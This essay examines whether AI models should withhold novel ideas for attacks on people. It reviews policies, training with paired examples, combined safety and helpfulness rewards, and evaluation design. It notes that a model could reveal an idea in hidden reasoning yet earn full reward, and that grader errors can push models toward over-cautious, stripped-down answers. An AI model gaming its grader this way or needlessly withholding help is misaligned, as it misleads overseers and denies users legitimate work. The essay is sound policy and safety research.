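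Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). In their letters, they cited a mass shooting in Canada and two suicides, including that of a 14-year-old who had told a chatbot about a plan. They argued that chatbots tend to mirror users' prompts and can therefore validate harmful impulses.

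The prosecutors asked companies to block information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to get around background checks. They wanted chatbots to switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user showed both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user called the conversation fiction or role play. They also wanted people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They asked companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs.

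These proposals fit the known cases well, because they deal with practical detail, encouragement and missed warnings. They would do little to stop an assistant from suggesting a new method of attack. A user who asked how somebody might attack a crowded place, without mentioning firearms or showing any intent, would not trigger the crisis protocol. An answer that described Method A in one general sentence would contain none of the information that the prosecutors want companies to block.

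## The case for and against treating novelty as a harm

The prosecutors' proposals leave open whether a developer should stop an assistant from offering a new attack idea when the answer contains no instructions. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. For some attacks, the idea is what would-be attackers lack.
2. Some people who hear the idea act on it, and would otherwise have done less harm.
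3. An assistant's answer can be where they hear it.
4. The expected harm is greater than what people lose if the assistant withholds the idea.

If all four are true of an idea, the assistant should leave it out. If any of them is false, the argument fails for that idea but may still hold for others.

### Whether attackers lack ideas

In August 2007, the economist Steven Levitt asked readers of his *New York Times* blog, Freakonomics, how they would attack if they were terrorists. He offered a scenario of his own and suggested that posting better ones could be a public service, because people who fight terrorism could prepare for them. Readers left nearly 600 comments by the following afternoon, according to TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror*. Many proposed attacks, while others accused Levitt of giving terrorists a how-to guide.

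Levitt told TechNewsWorld that terrorists "spend all day trying to think up plots" and that he would be amazed if his post taught them anything. In Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II*, he added that they have an almost endless choice of simple methods. But his example was a method that was widely reported in 2002, so it is weak evidence about methods nobody has used. His defence also conflicts with his reason for asking for ideas. He suspected that the ideas were "all old-hat" to the people fighting terrorism too, and if both sides already knew them, publishing them would do little harm but also little good.

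The security expert Bruce Schneier had held a similar contest a year earlier. He asked readers for unlikely but plausible "movie-plot threats", his name for the very specific scenarios he thought governments wasted effort on. He received 782 comments in a month, along with complaints that he was helping terrorists. Schneier (2006), in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, replied that good ideas are "a dime a dozen" and that the hard part is execution. Attackers have to find recruits, coordinate them and avoid mistakes.

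The contest is poor evidence of what attackers know. The entrants were readers of a security blog, and people with a grievance may be much less inventive. The rules specified a group of 20 to 30 attackers, which would face all the problems Schneier lists, but a lone attacker wouldn't need to recruit or coordinate anyone. Schneier noted that some entries needed little skill or equipment, and said this made the absence of attacks in the United States since 2001 puzzling.

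The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit his view better. In the 1990s, several people had already considered crashing an aircraft into a building, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The Commission thought the critical constraint was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.

Kingsley (2018), in the LessWrong post *Terrorism, Tylenol, and dangerous information*, takes the opposite view. Kingsley points out that vehicle attacks and product tampering needed little skill and no new technology, yet for decades almost nobody tried them. Kingsley thinks this is because attackers had not thought of them. They can follow an existing plan but seldom invent one, Kingsley believes, and clever readers wrongly assume that everybody else has had the same ideas. Something "publicly known" because it appears in a specialist paper may be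 known to very few potential attackers.

Both of Kingsley's examples are less clear than the post suggests. The post repeats the claim that there were hundreds of copycat tamperings, but the FDA had not confirmed most of them. Vehicle attacks had also happened occasionally for decades before they became common.

Al-Qaeda provides more direct evidence, because one of its leaders wrote down where its interest in biological weapons came from. In a memo to the group's military chief on 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) suggests that he may have meant a 1997 television appearance by the US defence secretary, William Cohen. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, believed instead that al-Qaeda became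 interested after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet was right, this was an ordinary copycat effect, but al-Zawahiri was in a better position to know.

The warnings were wrong about how easy the weapons were to make, at least for al-Qaeda. The group budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme. Its first scientist could not obtain what he needed, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. The memo is good evidence that a determined group can overlook an idea that specialists have known for decades. But the group also lacked the skill to use the idea, as Schneier would have predicted.

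Herbert Strauss, an analyst whom TechNewsWorld interviewed about Levitt's column, saw a narrower danger. He thought a public exchange of ideas becomes risky when someone reveals a weakness that isn't yet widely known and terrorists learn of it before the government can respond. Schneier's objection is weakest when the attack also needs only one person and little skill. Method A meets all these conditions by assumption. Nobody knows how many real ideas meet them, and compiling a list to find out would create the same danger.

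### Whether hearing an idea changes what people do

Gabriel Schoenfeld, a critic quoted in *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007), worried about people who already want to attack but are failing. His example was Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who struggled at a Minnesota flight school before his arrest in August 2001. Schoenfeld thought Moussaoui "might have only needed scant prompting" to find an easier way. Moussaoui already wanted to kill, and a new idea could have replaced his failing plot with one that worked.

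This partly answers the substitution objection, because the method a person would otherwise have used may be less deadly, or the person may never manage to use it. Studies of new suicide methods also suggest that they often only partly replace older ones.

A new idea can also make an attack less harmful if it leads someone to replace a reliable method with one that fails. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while a single gunman killed 49 at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. If al-Qaeda had spent more on biological weapons and less on its other plots, its enemies' warnings about those weapons might even have saved lives. The premise is therefore plausible only for ideas that work at least as well as what the person would otherwise have done.

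Attackers also tend to avoid untested methods, and a method that an assistant has just suggested has no record of success. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) describes two published checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists. One includes reliability and the other maturity, although nobody has tested either checklist against data.

Some of Kingsley's readers made a related objection, that the dangerous information was that an attack had succeeded and attracted attention, not that somebody could attempt it. One recalled that commentators in the early 2000s had asked why terrorists did not use various simple methods, and that this had no noticeable effect on what terrorists did. The failure of al-Qaeda's 2010 article on vehicle attacks supports this objection.

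But the first person to use a method has no successful example to copy. The Tylenol murderer and the first hijackers to demand money acted on ideas that hardly any criminal had used. They may have thought of these ideas themselves, which probably takes more commitment than reading them in a chat. The chance that someone who reads such an idea in a chat will act on it is therefore likely to be very small, but there is no good reason to think it is zero.

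### Whether an assistant could supply the idea

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds many scenarios in which AI invents an attack but much less evidence of a path "from an LLM [large language model] prompt to a previously undiscovered method". Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He considered the threat theoretical without more evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. In his report, which the UK Government published, Hall suggests that AI may eventually have its greatest impact by stirring up hostility between groups, rather than by helping to plan attacks.

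Hall's report covers 2023, and models in late 2026 are far more capable. Stevenson, writing for the British research centre CREST, builds on Hall's work but thinks AI is already starting to change how extremists operate, and lists "attack facilitation and innovation" among AI's uses. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A gradual effect could still include a few attacks that began with an assistant's idea.

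The premise also doesn't require an undiscovered method. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists rarely use cutting-edge knowledge and instead find new uses for things they can easily get. An assistant trained on many specialist fields could suggest such a use without inventing anything. The article's main reason for doubt is that chemical and biological weapons still take great skill to make and use. That is a good reason to doubt that an idea about Method B would do much harm on its own, but it doesn't apply to Method A.

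David Relman's safety test of a chatbot suggests that an assistant could supply a new idea for an attack, but nobody has documented an attack that began that way.

Another objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little if other models offer the same idea. CSIS expects terrorists to rely mainly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, so a user who gets no ideas from one assistant can try another. A rule is therefore less effective against people determined to find a new method. The objection is weaker for ideas that an assistant volunteers, because a user who did not ask for a new method has little reason to look for one elsewhere.

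### What withholding would cost

Levitt's appeal to public service had a serious precedent. The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management before the attacks, and wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". If people stop discussing new forms of attack, defenders may not prepare for them.

Yet some officials had imagined a suicide hijacking. In August 1999, analysts at the US aviation regulator included one in their scenarios but judged it unlikely. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner would hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because it seemed too unrealistic and would distract from their main subject, a war in Korea. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, held an exercise in 1998 about a stolen jet flying towards Washington. The exercise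 showed that the military had no procedure for getting the president's orders in time, and it ended without a clear solution.

The 9/11 Commission found that officials had not followed these ideas through. It describes four steps that analysts had developed to prevent surprise attacks:

- think about how an enemy might launch one
- identify signs that somebody is preparing it
- collect intelligence on those signs
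- adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities

If analysts had taken these steps for hijacked aircraft, they might have looked for suspicious flight training and understood the significance of Moussaoui's arrest. An idea is of little help to defenders unless it reaches an organisation that can take the later steps. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands.

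Fiction can help defenders too. Clarke credited Tom Clancy's thrillers more than intelligence warnings for his awareness of the danger from aircraft. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security consulted science-fiction writers about terrorist scenarios, according to Techdirt's *Homeland Security To Discuss Terrorist Scenarios With Sci-Fi Writers* (2007). Such meetings give defenders new ideas without publishing them, but a thriller also reaches people officials might not think to invite.

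When asked whether Levitt's blog could inspire an attack, Strauss replied, "Sure, but so could a novel." If a small chance of inspiring someone justified withholding an idea, the same reasoning would seem to count against much published fiction. But such a rule for an assistant would not stop novelists from inventing and publishing their own plots. They would lose some of the assistant's help with originality, which matters in a genre that depends on surprise, but could still get help with characters, suspense and the aftermath of an attack.

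Public debate would lose less if AI assistants treated novelty as a harm. The 9/11 Commission thought American opinion might have been different if the government had explained who Osama bin Laden was, what al-Qaeda intended and what it could do. People can discuss all of this, and whether their government is prepared, without learning an untried method of attack.

Schneier's view of security also weakens the case for sharing specific ideas. Adweek quoted his argument that money spent defending one target is wasted if terrorists choose another, so governments should spend more on finding terrorists and cutting off their funding. If he is right, a new scenario is of little use to attackers or defenders. But if some attackers do lack ideas, a new scenario could help them while still doing little for defenders, which is a reason to withhold it.

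He is probably too pessimistic about some defences. A defender who hears an idea first may close the gap before anybody uses it. If medicines had come in tamper-evident packaging before 1982, for example, somebody might have noticed the poisoned Tylenol capsules. The benefit depends on who hears the idea. A regulator or manufacturer can protect millions of people, but a guard can protect only one building, and an attacker can choose another. Most users of an assistant can't provide either kind of protection.

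In the earlier invented example, ChatGPT gives one new idea to 73,000 people a year, of whom 730 intend harm. With the values assumed for Method A, this would lead to about 1.3 additional attacks a year, which would clearly outweigh a small loss to everybody else from withholding the idea. If people were a hundred times less likely to adopt the idea, it would lead to one additional attack about every 76 years, or one for every 5.5 million answers. Withholding it would then be worthwhile only if this made the answers no more than very slightly worse.

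Withholding a new method that the assistant would have volunteered may well lose little, because the user did not ask for it and can still get a useful answer. The loss is much larger for a security professional who needs to know about a particular weakness. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that time and money spent on hypothetical AI-enabled terrorism cannot go to other counterterrorism work. Staff at an AI company who focus on hypothetical threats likewise have less time to address the practical detail and encouragement that appear in known cases.

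### Three readings of the conclusion

People who call novelty a harm can mean different things. They may mean it is a harm in itself, so any new attack idea counts against an answer, whatever its consequences. They may mean it multiplies other harms, so it makes a dangerous answer worse but adds nothing to a safe one. Or they may treat it only as evidence of how much the answer adds to what the person already knew or would easily have found. In that case, novelty stops mattering once we know directly how much the answer adds.

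Suppose the head of security at a concert hall gives an assistant a consultant's unpublished report describing Method A and asks it to summarize the report for the hall's directors. The method is highly novel because almost nobody who intends harm has thought of it, but the user already has the idea.

If novelty is a harm in itself, the assistant should leave Method A out, which would defeat the purpose of the summary. If novelty multiplies other harms, the assistant can mention the method but should be stricter about practical detail than with a familiar attack. If novelty is only evidence of contribution, the assistant can summarise the report in full, whether or not it believes the user's job title, because anyone who can supply the report already has the information in it.

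The table adds two other cases.

| Case | Harm in itself | Multiplies other harms | Evidence of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's own report | Leave the idea out | Include it, with less detail | Include it in full |
| New attack possible only in an invented fantasy world | Leave the idea out | Include it | Include it |
| Method A, volunteered to a user who asked a general question | Leave the idea out | Leave the idea out | Leave the idea out |

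The four premises concern what people do after hearing an idea, so they do not support calling novelty a harm in itself. For example, nobody can carry out an attack that is possible only in a fantasy world. A developer might still choose a strict rule because it is easy to apply, but it would lead to some pointless refusals.

Treating novelty as a multiplier is closer to the formula for added harm, in which a new idea does no damage if nobody can or will use it. But the multiplier must not reduce the weight given to instructions, because they also help people who already had the idea.

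Treating novelty as evidence explains the concert hall case best, as long as "would easily have found" means what the person would actually have done. A user who could find Method A in a public report might never have searched for it.

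## How a rule about novelty could be written and trained

If novelty matters because it shows how much an answer adds, a developer still has to write that into a policy and train a model to follow it. Parts of such a rule already exist.

### What current policies say

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to treat a bare new attack idea as a harm in itself, although both have policies that come close.

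Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. When a request could lead to harm, the company wants Claude to weigh several factors, three of which bear on Method A: how much Claude's help adds beyond what is freely available, whether Claude would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information, and how severe the harm would be, including how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. One general sentence about Method A adds a great deal but contains no steps, so the first factor weighs against giving it and the second weighs in favour. The constitution has no formula for combining the factors, so Claude has to use its judgement unless a fixed prohibition applies. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions one such prohibition, on helping with biological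 weapons.

"Freely available" is also a poor test of novelty, since it covers specialist reports that hardly any would-be attacker has read.

OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences could include somebody acting on a new idea, but the additions that Newsroom America lists concern context, oversight, human agency and social norms. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the most serious prohibitions had not changed and that the new version was similar in practice.

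In that predecessor, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to refuse requests for help with something illicit, including "improvements to user-provided plans". The assistant could translate or summarise restricted material supplied by the user, because this adds very little risk if the user already has it. It could not fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. An assistant should treat the concert hall's security report the same way if novelty is only evidence of what an answer adds.

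The closest thing to a novelty clause is in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff about the policy they used to train GPT-5. Under this policy, it matters whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and "ideation", meaning help with coming up with ideas, counts as one way of doing so. A question about the tactics of car thieves, for example, may receive only a broad overview of "commonly known methods". That wording seems to exclude Method A, but the policy also allows high-level, generalised help, which seems to include it. The policy also does not specify who has to know a method before it counts as commonly known.

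Companies also set thresholds for how dangerous a model's abilities can become before it needs stronger safeguards, and some of these thresholds mention novelty. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can help novices create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity also refers to new attack strategies that a model can devise and carry out. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to act on a model's ability to produce a working threat. The thresholds don't cover what an assistant should leave out of an answer about a crowded place.

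### Four rules and three requests

A developer could choose among at least four rules:

- **No novelty term.** The assistant considers technical detail and the user's intent, and ignores whether an idea is new.
- **Do not volunteer.** The assistant does not introduce a new method of attack, but may discuss one that the user has described.
- **Weigh selectively.** Novelty counts only if the attack would be easy to carry out or the losses would be catastrophic.
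- **Restrict everything new.** The assistant treats every new attack idea as restricted, whoever raised it.

Three users ask about an attack on a crowded venue. A novelist wants a method that readers won't have seen before. A venue's security manager wants to know what to prepare for. The third user complains for several messages about a local festival that banned him, then asks how somebody might attack it. The table shows how each rule would apply to them.

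| Rule | Novelist | Security manager | Angry user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty term | May get Method A in general terms | May get Method A, with advice on protection | No help if he states an intent to harm. Otherwise, may get Method A in general terms |
| Do not volunteer | A familiar or fictional method, and help with characters and suspense | Advice on familiar attacks and on any weakness the manager describes | No new method. The assistant talks to him about the ban and his anger |
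| Weigh selectively | As above for Method A, but a new plot that needs a large team and rare equipment is allowed | As above for Method A, but the assistant may raise new threats that are hard to carry out and limited in effect | As above |
| Restrict everything new | No new plots, even in a fantasy world | No discussion of a new weakness, even one the manager found | No new method |

The angry user is the best argument for having a novelty rule. He has a grievance but has not said that he wants to hurt anyone. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should usually assume good intentions when intent is unclear, and should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. If no other rule applies, he could receive the same sentence about Method A as the novelist. Once a user states a clear intent to cause harm, a novelty rule would add little, because the policy Yuan and colleagues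 describe requires the assistant to politely refuse even information it would otherwise provide.

If the rule leaves novelty out, nobody has to judge what is new. This is also close to how IPSO decides complaints in practice. But the rule fails when the idea is what an attacker lacks.

A rule that restricts everything new is the worst choice for defenders. If a security manager describes a gap in a venue's defences and asks how to close it, a refusal protects nobody, because the manager already knows about the gap.

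The other two options are harder to choose between. Weighing novelty selectively fits the formula for added harm better, but it requires the assistant to judge how hard an attack would be, and for whom. Whether a response breaks a "do not volunteer" rule depends partly on whether the user had already described the method, which a grader can check by reading the conversation. A sensible compromise would be to forbid volunteering by default, with exceptions for ideas that are clearly impractical or harmless, such as an attack that only works in a fantasy world.

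### Turning the rule into training data

Training does not always make a model follow its policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick.

The policy should include its reasons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced its earlier guidelines partly because Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. A rule about novelty is nearly always about new situations, so a list of forbidden methods would not be enough. A short version might read:

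> Do not introduce a method of attacking people unless attackers have already used it and the press has reported it widely. For some attacks, the idea is all a would-be attacker lacks. If the user has described a method, you may help protect people against it, but do not rate or improve it. Answer the rest of the question as fully as you can.

This replaces the unanswerable question of what would-be attackers know with the question of whether the press has widely reported such an attack, which a grader can usually answer.

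Developers can then use the policy to write example answers. Yuan and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers attach the policy to a user's question and tell a reasoning model to consult it. The model works through the policy before answering, and another model discards any unsafe answers. Developers then remove the policy from the question and train the assistant on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Azar reports that Anthropic also uses its constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank answers.

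A model trained on ordinary examples would probably learn the wrong rule. Most harmful answers in a typical collection contain both technical detail and a dangerous idea, so the model could learn to avoid the detail without learning to recognize novelty. The remedy is to write pairs of examples that match in length, tone, detail and potential damage, and differ only in whether the idea is new.

| What differs between the two examples | What the assistant should do |
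|---|---|
| The method it could introduce is widely reported in one and new in the other | Mention only the widely reported method |
| The user describes a widely reported method in one and a new one in the other | Help with protection in both |
| One describes a familiar method plainly, the other in strange technical language | Treat them alike |
| A new method works in the real world in one and only by magic in the other | Leave out only the real one |

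Only the first and last rows should produce different answers. Without the middle two, the model might learn that anything new or strange calls for caution. Mowshowitz criticises the updated Model Spec because any one of several principles would settle many of its new examples, so those examples teach little about hard cases. A pair of examples about novelty would have the same fault if the new method also came with instructions or an angry user.

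Such a collection could itself be dangerous, because half of the examples in the first row would describe attacks that nobody has tried. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec notes that detailed policies against revealing hazardous information can themselves contain it. One solution is to invent a world and tell the model which methods its inhabitants know. Another is to use a crime that has long been public and vary the date of the conversation, so that the model treats product tampering as new in 1981 and as familiar in 1983. Both avoid creating new ideas for attacks, but neither guarantees that the model will recognise novelty in the real world today. Checking that may still require a small, closely guarded set of realistic examples.

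### Scoring ideas and detail separately

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and another for safety (s), and multiply them:

**reward = h × s**

A completely unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns very little.

The safety score for a novelty rule needs two parts, one for technical detail and one for ideas. The table uses invented scores for four answers to the question about a crowded place. In the last three columns, s is the detail score alone, the average of the two scores, or the lower of the two.

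| Answer | h | Detail score | Idea score | Reward: detail alone | Reward: average | Reward: lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on protecting visitors | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same advice plus one sentence on Method A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for a familiar attack | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

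If the grader scores only detail, the answer with Method A gets the highest score because the extra idea makes it slightly more informative. Training would then encourage the assistant to volunteer new attacks. Averaging the two scores prevents that, but it gives step-by-step instructions for a familiar attack more than four times the reward of a refusal. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward avoids both problems.

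Even then, the answer with Method A gets a higher reward than a refusal. If the assistant never tried the first answer during training, it could learn to prefer Method A to refusing. An idea score below about 0.11 would prevent this, so graders should give the worst ideas a score close to zero. When the user has supplied the idea, the idea score should be 1, because repeating it adds nothing.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that also uses two scores. One model argues that an answer is harmful, another defends it, and both have to cite passages from a written policy. A third model then scores the answer from one to three for breaking the policy and from one to three for practical threat, and adds the two scores. A total of five or six is unsafe, and four is borderline. If the policy didn't mention novelty, a bare new idea might score only one for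 breaking it, and the answer would then be borderline at worst, even with a three for practical threat. The policy therefore has to mention novelty explicitly.

CourtGuard's main advantage here is that developers can replace the policy without retraining the grader. When Suleymanov and colleagues gave it a policy on Wikipedia vandalism, it classified 90% of 100 edits correctly. A developer could apply all four novelty rules to the same set of answers and see where the verdicts differ before training an assistant on any of them. Accuracy could be much lower for novelty, though, because novelty depends on what people outside the conversation know, while vandalism is usually visible in the edit itself.

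### Safe partial answers

The reward works only if the assistant can offer something better than a refusal. Yuan and colleagues trained models to choose among three kinds of answer. The model answers harmless questions in full. If part of a full answer would be unsafe, it gives a "safe-completion", which stays general and leaves out the dangerous part. If it can't safely help at all, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. The novelist should get a safe-completion that helps fully with the characters and uses a method of attack that is familiar or deliberately vague.

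To compare this method with ordinary refusal training, Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had the new kind. Both comparisons used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each.

GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two products differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of what the training did. In that experiment, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of answers safe after the new training and 87% after refusal training. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's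 in 30%, with the rest tied. The gain in helpfulness was much clearer than the gain in safety. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the automatic grader marked slightly more answers unsafe after the new training, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

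These results suggest that an assistant can leave out part of an answer and still be useful. They don't show that it can recognize and leave out a new idea, because Yuan and colleagues did not measure novelty. Safe-completion training might even make an assistant worse at this, since a model that has learned to replace instructions with high-level content could treat a general sentence about Method A as the safe version of a detailed answer. The idea score is meant to prevent this.

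The angry user may need a refusal that is also constructive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and useful without changing which requests are refused. An assistant could decline to discuss attacking the festival and still help him appeal against the ban.

### How the training could fail

**The assistant cannot tell which methods are new to which people.** It may treat a method that is routine in specialist reports as common knowledge. CourtGuard could make the same mistake, because its defending model may argue that information is available through legitimate channels. Conversely, a method that became notorious after the assistant's training ended will look new to it. Searching the web for widely reported attacks, rather than for any mention of the method, would help but not fully solve the problem. When in doubt, the assistant should leave out a method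 that it would be the first to mention. If the method turns out to be familiar, the user loses very little, whereas wrongly treating a new method as familiar could give thousands of people a new idea.

If an assistant refused to discuss only new and workable attacks, users could learn which ideas are promising from its refusals. Suppose a user lists 20 possible attacks and asks about each. If the assistant discusses 19 and declines to discuss one, the user knows which idea deserves attention. To prevent this, the assistant should treat every method a user proposes the same way, by offering help with protection and never rating how well an attack would work. The October 2025 Model Spec contains a similar rule for confidential information, under which a refusal should neither confirm nor deny what the assistant is protecting.

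Silence about Method A could conflict with honesty if the user asks whether the list of threats is complete. The assistant should not answer yes, but it can truthfully reply that it doesn't suggest untried methods of attack. It should give that reply whether or not it has one in mind, so that the user learns nothing about Method A.

Ideas can also leak through the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Yuan and colleagues' graders score only the final answer, so a model could describe Method A in full in its reasoning, leave it out of the answer and still earn the maximum reward. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of this reasoning, and the summary would have to follow the novelty rule too. A product that displays the full reasoning would show users Method A.

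**The assistant may become too cautious.** Graders will sometimes mistake a familiar method for a new one. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a slightly vaguer one has 0.8. If graders wrongly give the full answer a safety score of zero more than 11% of the time, the vaguer answer earns more on average. A flat refusal, with a score of 0.1, would earn more than the full answer only if graders were wrong 89% of the time. Answers are therefore more likely to lose useful content than to become refusals, and the lost content is harder to notice. Developers can reduce the problem by having graders check the harmless half of each pair for missing content and by measuring over-refusal separately.

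**The model may judge novelty by the wording.** Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A novelty rule could fail similarly if the model learned to associate new ideas with unusual words or science fiction. It would then treat a familiar attack as new if it were described in elaborate language, and Method A as ordinary if it were described plainly. Training on pairs of requests that differ only in wording would address this directly, but developers can't anticipate every way of describing an idea.

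A security manager who keeps getting general advice may switch to a less careful model or stop looking for weaknesses. The assistant can reduce this risk by helping fully with anything the manager describes, and by starting from what needs protection (entrances, crowd movement, communication and emergency access) rather than from a list of attacks. This review can uncover a weakness without the assistant proposing a way to exploit it. It will miss some threats, so certain professionals may need an exception to the rule.

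### Verified access for professionals

An assistant cannot verify a job title from a chat. If it gave Method A to anyone who claimed to work in security, an attacker could get it by lying. The company could instead check a person's identity, employer and role before the conversation, then apply different rules to that account.

The Model Spec suggests that an exception for verified experts would have to go at the system level, just below the highest level, called root. In the October 2025 version, users, app developers and OpenAI's own system messages cannot override root rules, but OpenAI can vary system-level rules by product or by user characteristics such as age. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 update. If OpenAI put a ban on volunteering new ideas at root level, even a verified expert could not lift it. If the ban were at the system level, OpenAI could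 relax it for verified accounts and still forbid instructions for weapons to everyone at root level.

Verification reduces N, the number of people intending harm who receive an idea. Suppose a company gives access to 10,000 security professionals, one of whom intends harm. With the values assumed for Method A, 1,000 people intending harm lead to 1.8 additional attacks, so one leads to 0.0018. If 1% of 10,000 unverified users intended harm, they would lead to 0.18 additional attacks, a hundred times as many.

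That calculation probably overstates the benefit of verification. A malicious insider knows the building and its routines, so c, the chance of carrying out the attack, could be well above the average. Criminals could also steal a verified account or pay somebody to use one. The company should therefore give verified users access only to new ideas that are relevant to their work, keep records of how they use that access, and withdraw it when it finds misuse.

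The benefits also depend on who qualifies. Access for a regulator or manufacturer justifies more risk than access for the manager of one venue. Small venues, charities and local festivals also need protection, but they may have nobody who can pass a formal check. Reporting new threats to a trusted public body may serve them better, because that body can issue general safety advice without describing the attack.

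## How to test whether an assistant follows the rule

An assistant trained not to volunteer new methods of attack may instead have learned to avoid technical detail, whether or not the method is new, or to avoid the whole subject of violence. Developers can't tell which rule it learned by counting refusals, so they need a test that varies novelty and detail separately.

### Four groups of prompts

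Suppose a developer writes 50 scenarios set in an imaginary country. In each one, the assistant has background notes, hidden from the user, that describe one method of attacking a crowd. Each scenario comes in four versions, which makes 200 prompts. The notes say either that the country's newspapers have reported the method widely or that nobody has ever used it, and they describe the method in either one general sentence or full instructions. The user always asks how somebody might attack a crowded place, and a grader records whether the assistant withheld the description in its notes.

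The developer also has to tell the assistant that its users live in this country. Otherwise, the assistant could reasonably treat the method as fiction and share it.

The table shows invented results.

| Share of answers withheld | Known method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4% (2 of 50) | 60% (30 of 50) | 56 points |
| Full instructions | 80% (40 of 50) | 96% (48 of 50) | 16 points |
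| Difference | 76 points | 36 points | |

The effect of each factor is the average of its two differences, and the interaction is the amount by which the effect of novelty changes when the notes contain instructions:

**effect of novelty = (56 + 16) / 2 = 36 points**

**effect of detail = (76 + 36) / 2 = 56 points**

**interaction = 16 − 56 = −40 points**

The interaction is negative because novelty matters much less once the notes contain instructions. This is partly because the assistant already withholds 80% of instructions for known methods, so novelty could add at most 20 points. But this ceiling doesn't fully explain the interaction, which also appears in the odds (answers withheld divided by answers not withheld), where there is no such ceiling. With one sentence, novelty raises the odds from 2/48 to 30/20, a factor of 36. With instructions, it raises them from 40/10 to 48/2, a factor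 of 6.

The 36-point average effect doesn't describe either row well. A developer worried about Method A should look at the 56-point gap in the top row, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 41 to 71 if the answers are independent. The group with new methods and full instructions also needs a second score, because an answer can leave out the instructions and still reveal the idea.

The wording has to stay the same across the groups of prompts. If the prompts about new methods were longer or more specific than the others, a difference in wording could look like an effect of novelty. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how wording affects red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. They gave an automated tester 45 versions of its instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks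 succeeded more often when the instructions named a very broad or very specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm.

### What each rule predicts

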